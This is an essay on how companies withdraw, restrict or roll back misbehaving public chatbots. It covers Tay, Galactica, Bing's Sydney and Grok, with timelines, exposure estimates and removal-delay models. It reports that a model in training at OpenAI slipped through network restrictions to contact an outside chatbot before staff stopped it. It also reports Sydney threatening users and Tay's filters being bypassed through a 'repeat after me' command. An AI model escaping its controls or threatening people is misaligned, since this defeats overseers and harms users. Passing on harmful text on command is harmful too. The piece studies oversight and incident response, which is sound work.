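# Public withdrawal of misbehaving chatbots, from Microsoft Tay to Grok on X

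## Four chatbots and the ways a developer can withdraw one

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. If a public chatbot starts to produce abuse, threats or falsehoods, the company that runs it can withdraw it, which means taking the chatbot, or its ability to answer in public, offline for a time or for good. The company can also restrict the chatbot, limiting what it can do while it keeps running, or roll it back to an earlier version of its code, instructions or model. Microsoft had to choose among these measures in public with Tay in 2016 and Bing's chat in 2023, as did Meta with Galactica in 2022 and Elon Musk's company xAI with Grok in 2025. Whether a company acted in time depends on how long the fault lasted and how many people had seen the results by the end.

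An AI system has no property, vote or standing in court, and it reaches the public through accounts, websites and apps that someone else can close. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, among the risks the company has to assess and reduce. If a more capable system manipulated people on a large scale, closing its channels would be one of the obvious things to try. These cases show how that has worked with cruder systems.

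### The four chatbots

Tay was an experimental chatbot that talked like a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit made it (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). On Twitter, Tay replied to anyone who wrote to it and picked up material from the exchanges. Some users fed it slurs and conspiracy talk, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages, including a denial of the Holocaust and abuse of a well-known game developer (Ingram, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, 2016).

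Meta AI, the research division of Facebook's parent company, developed Galactica. It was closer to a writing tool than a conversation partner. Visitors to its demo website typed a request and got back a summary, a solution or an encyclopedia-style article. Meta had trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, scientists who tried it found that it produced false and biased text in an authoritative tone, and visitors could easily get it to produce offensive material in the same style.

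The new Bing, which Microsoft (2023) describes as an "AI-enhanced web search experience", summarised search results, with a chat window beside them. The chat ran on a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the feature, and the name also came to refer to a persona that appeared in some conversations, often long ones. Its output included threats against users and, in a session with a *New York Times* reporter, declarations of love.

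xAI's chatbot, Grok, is available in several places, including an account on X (formerly Twitter) that replies publicly to users' posts. In July 2025 its replies turned antisemitic and praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and in one it called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update had brought discarded instructions back into use.

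### Language models and system prompts

Galactica, Bing's chat and Grok all depend on large language models. A language model is a program that continues a passage of text one short piece at a time, each piece being roughly a word or part of a word. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, adds one of the likelier ones to the passage, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The model learns these likelihoods in training, from the statistical connections between words in millions of samples. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so a model trained entirely on scientific text could still produce confident-sounding nonsense. Developers usually train the model further to make its answers helpful and inoffensive, with partial success.

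Everything in the passage affects what comes next, including earlier messages in the conversation, any web pages or posts the system has fetched, and the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before any user's message and that users do not normally see. xAI blamed instructions of this kind for Grok's behaviour. One told the chatbot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another read, in part, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". Neither mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI's account, reprinted by Engadget, the instructions made Grok favour an engaging answer over its other rules and echo whatever the user or the thread had already expressed, including hate speech.

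A developer can change a system prompt without retraining the model, so the prompt is easy both to break and to fix. A fault in the model itself, such as Galactica's, is much harder to remove.

Tay belongs to an earlier generation of chatbots, and Microsoft disclosed little about how it worked. Ingram calls it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Users had found that Tay would repeat a sentence on request, and at least some of its worst posts were such repetitions.

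### Three kinds of channel

The four chatbots' outputs reached people through three kinds of channels, which largely determined how the outputs spread.

Tay and Grok posted through public accounts on a posting platform, a social network where a chatbot's outputs appear as public posts. When someone asks Grok a question on X, other people can read and repost the answer, or come across it because the network's software put it in their feeds. A single output may therefore have one reader or a million. The immediate audience also gives users an incentive to coax shocking replies out of the chatbot. However, the original post is in one known place, where the developer or the platform can delete it.

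Galactica had a demo website that anyone could use. Its text appeared only on the screen of the visitor who had typed the request. Other people could see it only through a copy, meaning a screenshot, quotation, archive or repost that survives deletion of the original. Many of the researchers who used the demo posted its flawed results on social media, according to Computing.

Bing's chat took place in a private window, so each answer again had one reader, at first someone whom Microsoft had admitted from a waiting list. But a conversation could run for a couple of hours, with each exchange feeding into the next, so the chat had more room to drift than it would in a single request on a demo page. The wider public saw Sydney's answers almost entirely through copies, including transcripts in widely read newspapers.

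The number of faulty outputs is therefore a poor guide to exposure, the number of times people saw them. The value of acting quickly also depends on where the chatbot's outputs appear. On a public account, deleting a post quickly can prevent many later views. How quickly the developer has to act depends on the post's half-life, the time by which it has received half of all the views it will ever get. With a demo or a private window, the developer can stop new outputs but can't delete the copies on other people's pages.

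### What each measure stops

Developers have six main measures available, and they often combine them.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the model | All new outputs, on every channel that the developer runs | Existing posts, copies, and model files in other hands |
| Silencing the account | New posts from that account | Existing posts, and the same model in an app or on a website |
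| Restricting use | The kind of use that the developer connects with the fault | The fault itself, which may reappear within the permitted use |
| Rollback | Faults that arrived with a recent change | Faults older than the change, and everything already published |
| Deleting past outputs | Further views of the originals | Copies, and the chatbot's ability to produce more |
| Withdrawing model files | New downloads | Files that people have already downloaded |

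The last measure applies only where a developer has published the model itself, as a file of the numbers that training produced. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model, and the developer cannot switch it off. A developer can also take one measure without another. When Meta paused the Galactica demo, it closed that channel to the general public but told researchers in the same announcement that the models were still available to them.

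The right measure depends on where the fault lies. A rollback needs a sound earlier version. Grok plausibly had one, since xAI traced the trouble to a single update. Galactica did not, because the model had tended to invent things from the start. Restoring Tay to its launch-day state would have left it open to the same manipulation by the same users. Restriction makes sense when the fault appears in only one kind of use, as Microsoft thought Bing's did. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to early users, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and announced a cap of five turns per session, each turn being one question and one reply. Because the model stayed in use, the cap could help only to the extent that Microsoft had diagnosed the fault correctly.

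The ability to silence an account and delete its posts also depends on who controls the account and the platform. Microsoft could log in to Tay's account, but another company ran Twitter. xAI and X had the same owner, who therefore controlled both the chatbot and the platform.

### Two ways to time a response

Time from fault is the time from the start of the faulty behaviour to the developer's effective action against it. Time from notice is the time from the first public report of the fault to that same action. The difference between them is how long the chatbot misbehaved before anyone reported it publicly.

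Suppose a railway company runs a chatbot on a public account, and an update at six o'clock on a Friday evening makes it insult passengers who write in Welsh. Few do so over the weekend, and the first public complaint appears at eight on Monday morning. The company silences the account 20 minutes later. Its time from notice is 20 minutes, but its time from fault is 62 hours and 20 minutes. Now suppose that a rival's chatbot goes wrong at eight in the morning, draws a complaint five minutes later and stays up until five past two in the afternoon. The rival took 18 times as long to act on the complaint, yet its fault lasted about a tenth as long. The railway company responded quickly to the complaint but barely monitored its chatbot, while the rival heard about its fault within minutes but was slow to act. A reader with only one of the two figures would misjudge one of the companies.

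"Effective" action means the step that ended the faulty behaviour, so the measured time continues if the developer deletes a few posts while the chatbot produces more. The start of the fault can also be hard to date. An update may go live some hours before the first bad output, and if nobody can date that output, measuring from the update gives only an upper limit for the time from fault. Outsiders can date the first public report more easily than the moment the developer's own staff noticed, which they usually know only from the developer. If a developer catches a fault before anyone outside does, there is no time from notice to measure.

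Between fault and remedy, people have to notice the fault, decide what to do about it, and act. Afterwards, the developer should explain what happened. The explanation comes too late to shorten either measure, but outsiders often learn from it when the fault began, so the developer is often the main source for how quickly it responded.

Planning can shorten the earlier stages. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) sets out a scheme from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for handling incidents with AI models already in public use. Its four steps are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Developers make many of the decisions during preparation, when they choose which events count as triggers, such as unusual patterns of use or outside reports of misuse, and write down who does what when one occurs.

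A developer can cut off a model's output very quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November statement on how the company trains, tests and releases its most capable models, reports that a central system called Control Room can stop the model output of an internal research job within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. As The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains, every job carries an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it fulfils a request. Once a stop instruction has arrived, Control Room refuses permission. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions that lets the system cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room does not cover public chatbots, which OpenAI could already take down by separate means, according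 to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The 35 seconds also exclude the time people take to notice a problem and decide to stop the model.

Those stages can take far longer, even inside a laboratory that is monitoring its models. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in the network restrictions around it and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that an automatic monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. In its own account, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI admits to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", and about two and a half hours passed before staff shut it down manually.

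## How to estimate how far a chatbot's outputs have spread

The model at OpenAI had no public audience during the two and a half hours before staff shut it down. A chatbot that posts on a social network can have a large audience within minutes, so the harm caused by a delay depends on how many people see its posts and how soon. This spread is hard to estimate, partly because a figure in a news report may refer to any of four quantities.

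| Quantity | Who holds the data | What an outsider can count |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs produced | The developer, and the platform in the case of public posts | Public posts, until someone deletes them; nothing from a private window or a demo |
| Harmful outputs | Nobody, until someone reads and classifies the outputs | A sample of the public posts, under a stated definition of harm |
| Exposure | The platform for public posts, the developer for a private window or a demo | Views of public posts, if the platform displays them |
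| Copies | Nobody in full; each website knows only its own | Public posts and articles that turn up in a search for the text |

Outsiders can count a chatbot's outputs fairly well while its public account is still up. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 452,045 of Grok's posts on X from 7 March to 28 May 2025. X limits how many results a single query can return, so they ran a separate query for each minute of the period. They then looked up the request behind each reply and dropped any pair in which either post was no longer retrievable, for instance because someone had deleted it, which left 169,137 pairs. Such gaps may not matter much in a study of ordinary use, but they matter a great deal after a scandal, because the posts that the developer deleted are mostly the ones an investigator wants to count.

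Counting harmful outputs also requires a definition of harm, and people apply definitions differently. Someone counting Tay's harmful posts has to decide whether a slur that a user told it to repeat counts the same as one it came up with. People also disagree about simpler labels. Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort the Grok exchanges by purpose and topic, and had two research assistants label 500 of them as a check. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the assistants scored 0.67 for purpose and 0.56 for broad topics such as politics and health.

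The best public source on exposure is the view count that Twitter began to display on every tweet in December 2022. Before then, only an account's owner could look up its tweets' views, so only Microsoft could have checked Tay's. X's *About view counts* defines a view as any logged-in person seeing the post anywhere on the site. The same person can be counted more than once, and authors' views of their own posts count too, but views of a post embedded in a news article do not. The count can therefore be higher or lower than the post's reach, which is the number of different people who saw it.

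When researchers have no view counts, they have to infer exposure from what users did. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), for instance, models each user as seeing a fixed number of posts plus a multiple of the number they retweeted in the previous period. This may be adequate for comparing policies across a whole network, but it is little help in estimating how many people saw a particular post.

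Copies, such as screenshots, are the hardest to count. X may have some data on how many screenshots people take. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the platform's ranking code counts screenshots as positive engagement. But even a complete record of screenshots would not show which ones people later posted elsewhere.

### Why follower numbers mislead

Follower counts are a poor substitute for missing view counts when a bot mostly posts replies. According to a Twitter help page from February 2015, about a year before Tay, a reply appeared in the home timelines only of people who followed both the sender and the recipient. If a bot with 200,000 followers replied to someone with 300, and 20 people followed both, the reply would appear in only those 20 people's timelines. Others could still find it by opening the conversation, but most of the bot's followers would never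 see it.

X's current rule is looser and puts replies in the home timelines of "relevant people", such as those who follow both the author and someone else in the conversation. The "For You" feed, where software picks the posts, can also show a reply to people who follow neither person. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code X released in 2025 multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it is a reply and by 0.75 again if the reader does not follow its author, so a reply from someone the reader does not follow keeps about 56% of its original score. These are default settings, which X can change.

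The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had only 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. Commercial estimates can be much higher than actual view counts. *X Insights metrics Views vs. Est. Reach vs. Est. Impressions* (2026), a customer's question on the forum of the media-monitoring company Meltwater, quotes a definition of "estimated impressions" that counts all of an author's followers again for every post. If the imaginary bot posted 1,000 replies, this method would give 200 million impressions, even if only a few dozen people had seen each reply.

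Follower counts can also underestimate reach, since a reply that a celebrity reposts may reach far more people than follow the bot. Multiplying the number of posts by the median views gives too low a figure as well, because a few posts get most of the views. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) reports a median of 7 views and a mean of 46 for a sample of ordinary tweets followed for about half an hour. About one tweet in 200 had more than 1,000 views, and the most popular had 43,870. To estimate exposure properly, one has to add up the views of the actual posts, taking particular care to find the few that went viral.

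### How quickly people see a post

Pfeffer and colleagues also provide the best direct evidence on speed. In January 2023, soon after Twitter had made view counts available to researchers, they took about 5,000 tweets, excluding retweets, and recorded each one's view count 1,000 times over eleven hours and once more after a day. Tweets that had any views took a median of 79.5 minutes and a mean of 131.6 minutes to reach half of their 24-hour total. In a larger set of tweets, which they checked more often over a shorter period, views came in fastest 72 seconds after posting, on average.

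The figure of about 80 minutes somewhat understates the half-life, because it is the median time tweets took to reach half of their first day's views, not half of all the views they will ever get. About a third of the tweets gained more than another 10% between the first day and the third, and one in twenty gained more than 50%. The median also gives a tweet with five views the same weight as one with 50,000. The measurements are nearly four years old, from before X rebuilt the software behind its feed.

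Widely seen posts seem to keep drawing views for much longer. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied community notes, which are corrections that X's users write and rate. X attaches a note to a misleading post if enough raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. From March to June 2023, the researchers followed 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note, and recorded their views every five minutes for three weeks. X attached a note to 6,757 of them. To estimate what would have happened without the note, the researchers compared each of these posts with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

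In one study, a note reduced the views a post got afterwards by 13.5%, but reduced its total views by only 5.5%, because many people had already seen it. These percentages imply that roughly 59% of the total views came before the note and 41% after it, since 13.5% of the later views equals 5.5% of the total. Yet half of the notes took about 23 hours or more to appear. If the posts had an 80-minute half-life, almost all of their views would have come before then.

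Reposts show the same slow decline. By the same arithmetic, posts that got their note within 12 hours had already received about half of the reposts they would otherwise have had. The share was 72% for notes that took 12 to 23 hours and 89% for those that took 23 to 47 hours. These posts were unusual. They averaged 2.7 million views, and a post that is still spreading is probably more likely to attract a note. But the posts that make a chatbot notorious are unusual too, so I would not rely on the 80-minute figure for them.

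### What a delay in removal costs

Views are only part of the problem, because a harmful post can also prompt people to write more of the same. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled this with a self-exciting process, a mathematical model in which events make further events more likely, as when earthquakes trigger aftershocks. Each post sets off other posts, at a rate that starts high and then declines, and each of those can set off more.

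Two numbers describe how a topic spreads. The first, *n*, is the average number of further harmful posts that a harmful post directly sets off. The second, the half-life, is here the time by which half of those direct reactions have appeared. It is based on reactions rather than views, so it isn't comparable with the 80 minutes above.

If *n* is 0.75, one post leads to 0.75 others on average, those lead to 0.56, and so on. Including the first post, the total comes to 1/(1 − *n*), or 4. Now suppose that moderators remove every harmful post after a delay *d*. Each post then has time to set off only *n_d* others, where *n_d* is smaller than *n*, and the total falls to 1/(1 − *n_d*). The share of harm avoided is therefore

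1 − (1 − *n*)/(1 − *n_d*).

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to 479,051 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst, all from the second half of 2022. The median *n* was 0.75 for #climatescam and 0.44 for the nationalist hashtags, and the median half-lives were 7.5 and 14 minutes. Removing content after 24 hours, the limit they took from EU rules, would avoid about 29% of the harm for #climatescam and 13% for the nationalist hashtags.

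Removal after a day can still limit the spread, even with a half-life of 7.5 minutes, because reactions in this model tail off slowly after the initial rush. With the #climatescam figures, 14% of the direct reactions are still to come after 24 hours. Preventing those also prevents everything they would have set off, so the total falls from 4 posts to about 2.8. This is also why removal achieves more for #climatescam despite its shorter half-life. Earlier removal prevents more posts, and the same formula gives a 47% reduction for removal after one hour.

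These percentages come from a fitted model, since the study did not remove any posts. Schneider and Rizoiu did not identify which tweets were harmful, and assumed that harmful and harmless tweets on a topic spread in the same way. They also assumed that moderators would remove every harmful reaction after the same delay as the original post, but a chatbot's developer can usually delete only the chatbot's own posts. If the developer deletes only the first post, after 24 hours, the #climatescam figures give a reduction of about 10% instead of 29%.

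Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results for fast removal in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. They simulated about 10,000 accounts posting and resharing messages in a network based on real Twitter followers. When average removal took less than about nine hours, it prevented nearly all of the exposure to illegal content. At an average of one day it prevented about 60%, and beyond several weeks it made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation. The results are probably better partly because removal in the simulation deletes a message from every user's feed at once, including reshared copies. The simulation also leaves out posts that a platform recommends from accounts a user does not follow.

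Truong and colleagues compared these delays with what platforms reported to an EU database in 2024. The estimated average time from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. The researchers excluded X because its data looked suspicious. Most platforms also report that they usually act within 24 hours of a notification, which suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone flags the content.

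### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the half-life and the delay interact. Suppose that the rate at which people see a post halves every *h* minutes. If the developer deletes the post after *d* minutes, it has already had a share of its eventual views equal to

1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*).

With a half-life of 80 minutes, that is 41% after one hour and 79% after three.

A malfunctioning bot usually produces many posts, and when the developer deletes them all at once, some are hours old and others have only just appeared. If the bot posts steadily for a time *T* and the developer deletes everything at the end, the average share is

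1 − (*h*/(*T* ln 2))(1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table gives the results for 80 minutes and, since widely seen posts appear to last longer, for 12 hours.

| Time until the developer deletes everything | Views already received, half-life of 80 minutes | Views already received, half-life of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22% | 3% |
| 3 hours | 49% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 88% | 35% |

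These shares are illustrative. Nobody measured them for Tay, Galactica, Sydney or Grok, and the formula does not apply to text that appeared only on one visitor's screen.

It helps to separate the benefits of deleting old posts from those of stopping new ones. With an 80-minute half-life, deleting every old post prevents at most the views that 115 minutes' worth of posts (*h*/ln 2) would eventually have received, however long the bot has been running. Every extra hour of posting adds another hour's worth of views. A developer who needs time to decide which posts to delete should therefore silence the account first. With a 12-hour half-life, deletion can prevent up to about 17 hours' worth of views, so it matters much more.

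The formula has several weaknesses even for posts on a public account. Interest does not halve at regular intervals. Pfeffer and colleagues found that some tweets quickly stopped gaining views, while others kept gaining them at a slowly falling rate. Bots also don't post steadily, especially when users are competing to provoke them. The most serious weakness is that the formula covers only the original posts.

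### Copies and new waves of attention

A screenshot of a deleted post is a new post, with a new audience and its own period of circulation. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code for X's "For You" feed has a fixed rule that drops any post more than 48 hours old before ranking. The rule limits how long the feed can promote the original, but a screenshot posted on the third day is eligible for another 48 hours. A news report can also renew the spread, on a much larger scale, and may reach people who have never used X.

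Copies may also circulate longer on other sites. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) measured how long news videos took to get half of their first day's views and found averages of 4 to 15 hours, depending on the country. That is several times the figure for tweets, even though both measurements stop after 24 hours.

The most detailed evidence on what happens elsewhere after a platform blocks a post concerns Donald Trump. Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, examined 1,149 of his political tweets from 1 November 2020 to 8 January 2021, the day Twitter suspended his account. Twitter took no action on 830 of them, put a warning label on 303 and blocked 16. Blocking usually meant hiding the tweet behind a notice and preventing people from liking, retweeting or replying to it, but the 16 also include tweets that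 Trump had to delete before he could post again.

Blocking worked on Twitter itself. On average it came within an hour of posting, and retweets then almost stopped. In that first hour, though, the blocked tweets had gained retweets faster than the others.

Sanderson and colleagues then searched Facebook, Instagram and Reddit for the same messages during the 24 hours after each tweet. They looked for links and quoted text, and on Facebook and Instagram they could also find screenshots by searching for words inside images. On all three sites, people posted the blocked messages more often on average than the labelled or untouched ones. On Facebook, copies of blocked messages also appeared on pages with more subscribers and drew more reactions. On Reddit, they appeared in communities with more than five times as many subscribers. But on Instagram, they drew the fewest reactions.

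This does not show that blocking made the messages spread. Twitter reserved blocking for the worst violations, and those may have been the messages people most wanted to share anyway. Users may also have turned to other sites because they could no longer retweet, or reposted the messages in protest. Sanderson and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. With only 16 blocked tweets, a few very popular ones could have affected the averages a lot. A sitting president's words would also have attracted coverage whatever Twitter did, which is less true of a chatbot's.

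The study shows that blocking a post within an hour can stop it on one platform while copies continue to spread on others. The number of people who saw those copies is unknown. On Facebook and Reddit, Sanderson and colleagues had to judge visibility by subscriber counts, which have the same weakness as a bot's follower count. Their Facebook and Instagram data also covered mainly large public pages and groups, so copies in private messages and on most personal accounts are missing.

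## Taking an account offline: Tay on Twitter, March 2016

Tay was online for 16 hours, as most accounts say, but the offensive tweets began well after the launch, so Microsoft took less time than that to withdraw it once they started. Calculating how much less requires exact times for events that newspapers dated only as "Wednesday" or "overnight". Twitter's numbering of tweets helps establish some of these times.

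### Dating a tweet from its number

Every tweet has a number, which appears in its web address. Most of the number is a clock reading, in milliseconds from a starting point in November 2010. The last 22 binary digits only distinguish tweets that Twitter numbered in the same millisecond. Dividing the number by 2²², or 4,194,304, and dropping the remainder (a right shift by 22 bits, in programming terms) leaves the clock reading. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts it to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the date from which most computers count.

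Tay's last tweet before the shutdown was "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016) links to it, and the link contains the tweet's number, 712856578567839745, which encodes the time of posting. Dividing the number by 4,194,304 and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives 1,458,793,227,222 milliseconds since the start of 1970, or 04:20:27 UTC on 24 March 2016. That was 12:20 am on the US East Coast and 9:20 pm the previous evening at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) also puts the tweet just past midnight. The same method works for deleted tweets if an old article still has the link.

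*Tay AI*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, lists the first tweet at 8:14 am but gives no time zone. The time is almost certainly Eastern, which would mean Tay was public for 16 hours and 6 minutes. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) gives 16 hours, while Pacific time would make it 13.

### From launch to last tweet

Tay spent its first hours on harmless banter and lame jokes, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. At about 2 pm Eastern, someone started a thread about it on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Users there began sharing screenshots of their exchanges with Tay almost at once. They tried to get it to talk about Hitler and Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games. The thread eventually had 315 replies.

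The best account of what came next is on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. Thomas does not state a time zone either, but the time he gives for the first /pol/ thread, 11:00 am, matches Know Your Meme's 2 pm Eastern if he was using Pacific time. If so, a Twitter user discovered the command "repeat after me" by accident at about 7:50 pm Eastern. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example to prove that it worked. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that word also spread on 8chan, a similar forum.

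| Eastern time | Event | Distance from the last tweet |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 am, 23 March | First tweet | 16 hours 6 minutes before |
| About 2 pm | First thread on /pol/ | About 10 hours 20 minutes before |
| About 7:50 pm | A user finds "repeat after me" | About 4 hours 30 minutes before |
| 7:55 pm | Instructions appear on /pol/ | 4 hours 25 minutes before |
| 12:20 am, 24 March | Last tweet | |
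| 1:56 am | A user posts the screenshots that several news sites later embed | 96 minutes after |
| By 6:50 am | Microsoft is deleting offensive tweets | Up to 6 hours 30 minutes after |

It is unclear how much Microsoft's staff did before they switched Tay off. Know Your Meme reports that they deleted racist tweets and altered the bot throughout the first day, while The Verge reports that the clean-up began the following morning. Reporters saw tweets disappear on 24 March, including one that a Washington Post reporter was writing about at the time (*Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac*, 2016).

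The Washington Post also suspected that staff had stepped in on the first day. Tay had answered one user's question about supporting Gamergate with "i think i do", but it gave other users nearly identical replies condemning the campaign. Someone may have written those replies during the day, or they may equally have been in place from the start, as Exploring Possibility Space assumed, since Tay had safe stock answers on other sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police. A prepared answer triggered only by certain wordings would also explain the mixed replies, so they do not prove that Microsoft had noticed the trouble by then.

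Nobody has established when Tay posted its first offensive tweet. Microsoft took about four and a half hours to end the fault if it began when users found "repeat after me", or ten hours and 20 minutes if it began with the first /pol/ thread. The second figure is probably too high for the worst tweets, because Thomas found plenty of trolling in the early threads but no sign that the trolls understood how Tay worked or had managed to corrupt it.

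Time from notice depends on what counts as a public report. The instructions on 4chan's /pol/ board described the flaw openly, and Microsoft acted 4 hours and 25 minutes later. But a company might reasonably not be reading 4chan, and the news articles that made Tay notorious came out after it had stopped tweeting. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay had insulted, posted a complaint overnight, possibly before the shutdown. If only press reports count, time from notice can't be measured. If the /pol/ instructions count, the two measures are nearly equal, at about four and a half hours, because the people who found the flaw publicised it within minutes. They found it at 4:50 pm Seattle time, around the end of the working day.

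### The fault

BuzzFeed News describes an exchange in which a user tried to provoke an antisemitic remark and Tay declined to comment on such issues. When the user then told Tay to repeat the remark, it did. So Tay had some ability to deflect and some filters for vulgarity, but "repeat after me" bypassed them.

Many people concluded that Tay had learned to be racist. BuzzFeed News wrote that the bot absorbed the abuse and then produced it unprompted, and Reason (2016) reported that Tay drew on racist remarks when it answered other people. Thomas at first believed something similar, but he corrected his post after he looked for text from "repeat after me" exchanges that had resurfaced later and found none. He came to think the command was a fixed rule that developers had forgotten to remove. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a security blog post, traces the rule to ALICE, an open-source chatbot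 library. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code, and Microsoft has never confirmed or denied the theory.

Tay clearly produced some offensive replies without being told to repeat them. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache, and nobody in it had used the repeat command. To him the reply looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that builds sentences from a large body of text, in which case the trolls had little to do with it. The Verge found one admiring and one hostile remark about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, and nobody had asked Tay to repeat those either. Users also sent Tay pictures of Hitler to abuse a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

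Disabling only the "repeat after me" command would have stopped most of the worst tweets that evening, but Tay could still have made remarks like the one about Gervais. Staff would also have had to work out first which tweets came from the command. Taking Tay offline stopped every kind of offensive tweet without staff needing to know the cause, which is a strong argument for withdrawal when the causes are still unclear.

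### An attack or a bad design

Microsoft apologised on 25 March in a blog post by Peter Lee, the head of its research arm. The post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), attributes the tweets to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited one vulnerability. Lee wrote that the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had made a "critical oversight" about this attack. He took full responsibility for failing to foresee it but did not identify the vulnerability. He said Microsoft chose Twitter because it was the logical place for Tay to learn from a very large number of people. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, already had some 40 million users.

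Critics accepted most of these facts but said the attack was not hard to foresee. "I can't believe they didn't see this coming," the computer scientist Kris Hammond says in Inquirer's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online* (2016). Caroline Sinders, who designed chatbots for another company, called Tay bad design because a system that learns from whatever people tell it needs constant maintenance. Quinn argued that designers should always ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. There was also a precedent from the year before, when Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot to post passages from *Mein Kampf* (Fortune, 2016).

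Reason doubted that the attack had needed coordination. The /pol/ thread partly supports Lee, since users there pooled their discoveries. But one person found the command by accident, and using it took a single message. Coordination probably increased the number of offensive tweets, but Tay would have produced some without it.

Neff and Nagy conducted the main academic study of how people understood the episode. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April, and read them for recurring themes. One group treated Tay as a victim, a naive program that reflected an ugly society. Another treated it as a threat and compared it to the machines in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy do not report how common each view was, and their sample includes only people who chose to tweet about Tay.

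They find neither view satisfactory. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that comes out of a program and its users together and that neither alone can explain. Their main evidence is XiaoIce, which used similar technology and by all accounts behaved well on Chinese networks, where conversations are less public. I think this comparison weakens Microsoft's defence. If a chatbot's behaviour depends that much on where people talk to it, then success in China was poor evidence that Tay would be safe on Twitter, which was already notorious for harassment. But the comparison cannot show how much the publicity mattered, because the Chinese networks also differ in their users, language and censorship.

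*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) argues that everyone who interacted with Tay bears some responsibility for what it did, but that only Microsoft has to answer for it. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft should have known better, since the state of the art was already higher, but gave the company credit for owning the mistake.

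### How far the tweets spread

The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets on Tay's account on 24 March, an average of about 6,000 an hour over 16 hours. At that rate, Tay would have posted about 27,000 tweets between the time users discovered "repeat after me" and the shutdown.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many of Tay's tweets were offensive. In April 2016 Lisa Heinz, a doctoral student, asked a mailing list of internet researchers whether anyone had saved them. The replies in *TayTweets Dataset?* (Heinz, 2016) turned up only some archived pages and a collection of screenshots. Heinz pointed out that screenshots would over-represent the most inflammatory tweets and cover a tiny fraction of the total. One member of the list searched a licensed archive and found about 122,000 tweets from 23 and 24 March that mentioned Tay, but none by Tay.

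It is just as hard to establish how many people saw Tay's tweets. Neff and Nagy report that the account had 189,000 followers by the end of April, but many of them may have followed it because of the scandal. Most of the tweets were replies, which few of Tay's followers would have seen.

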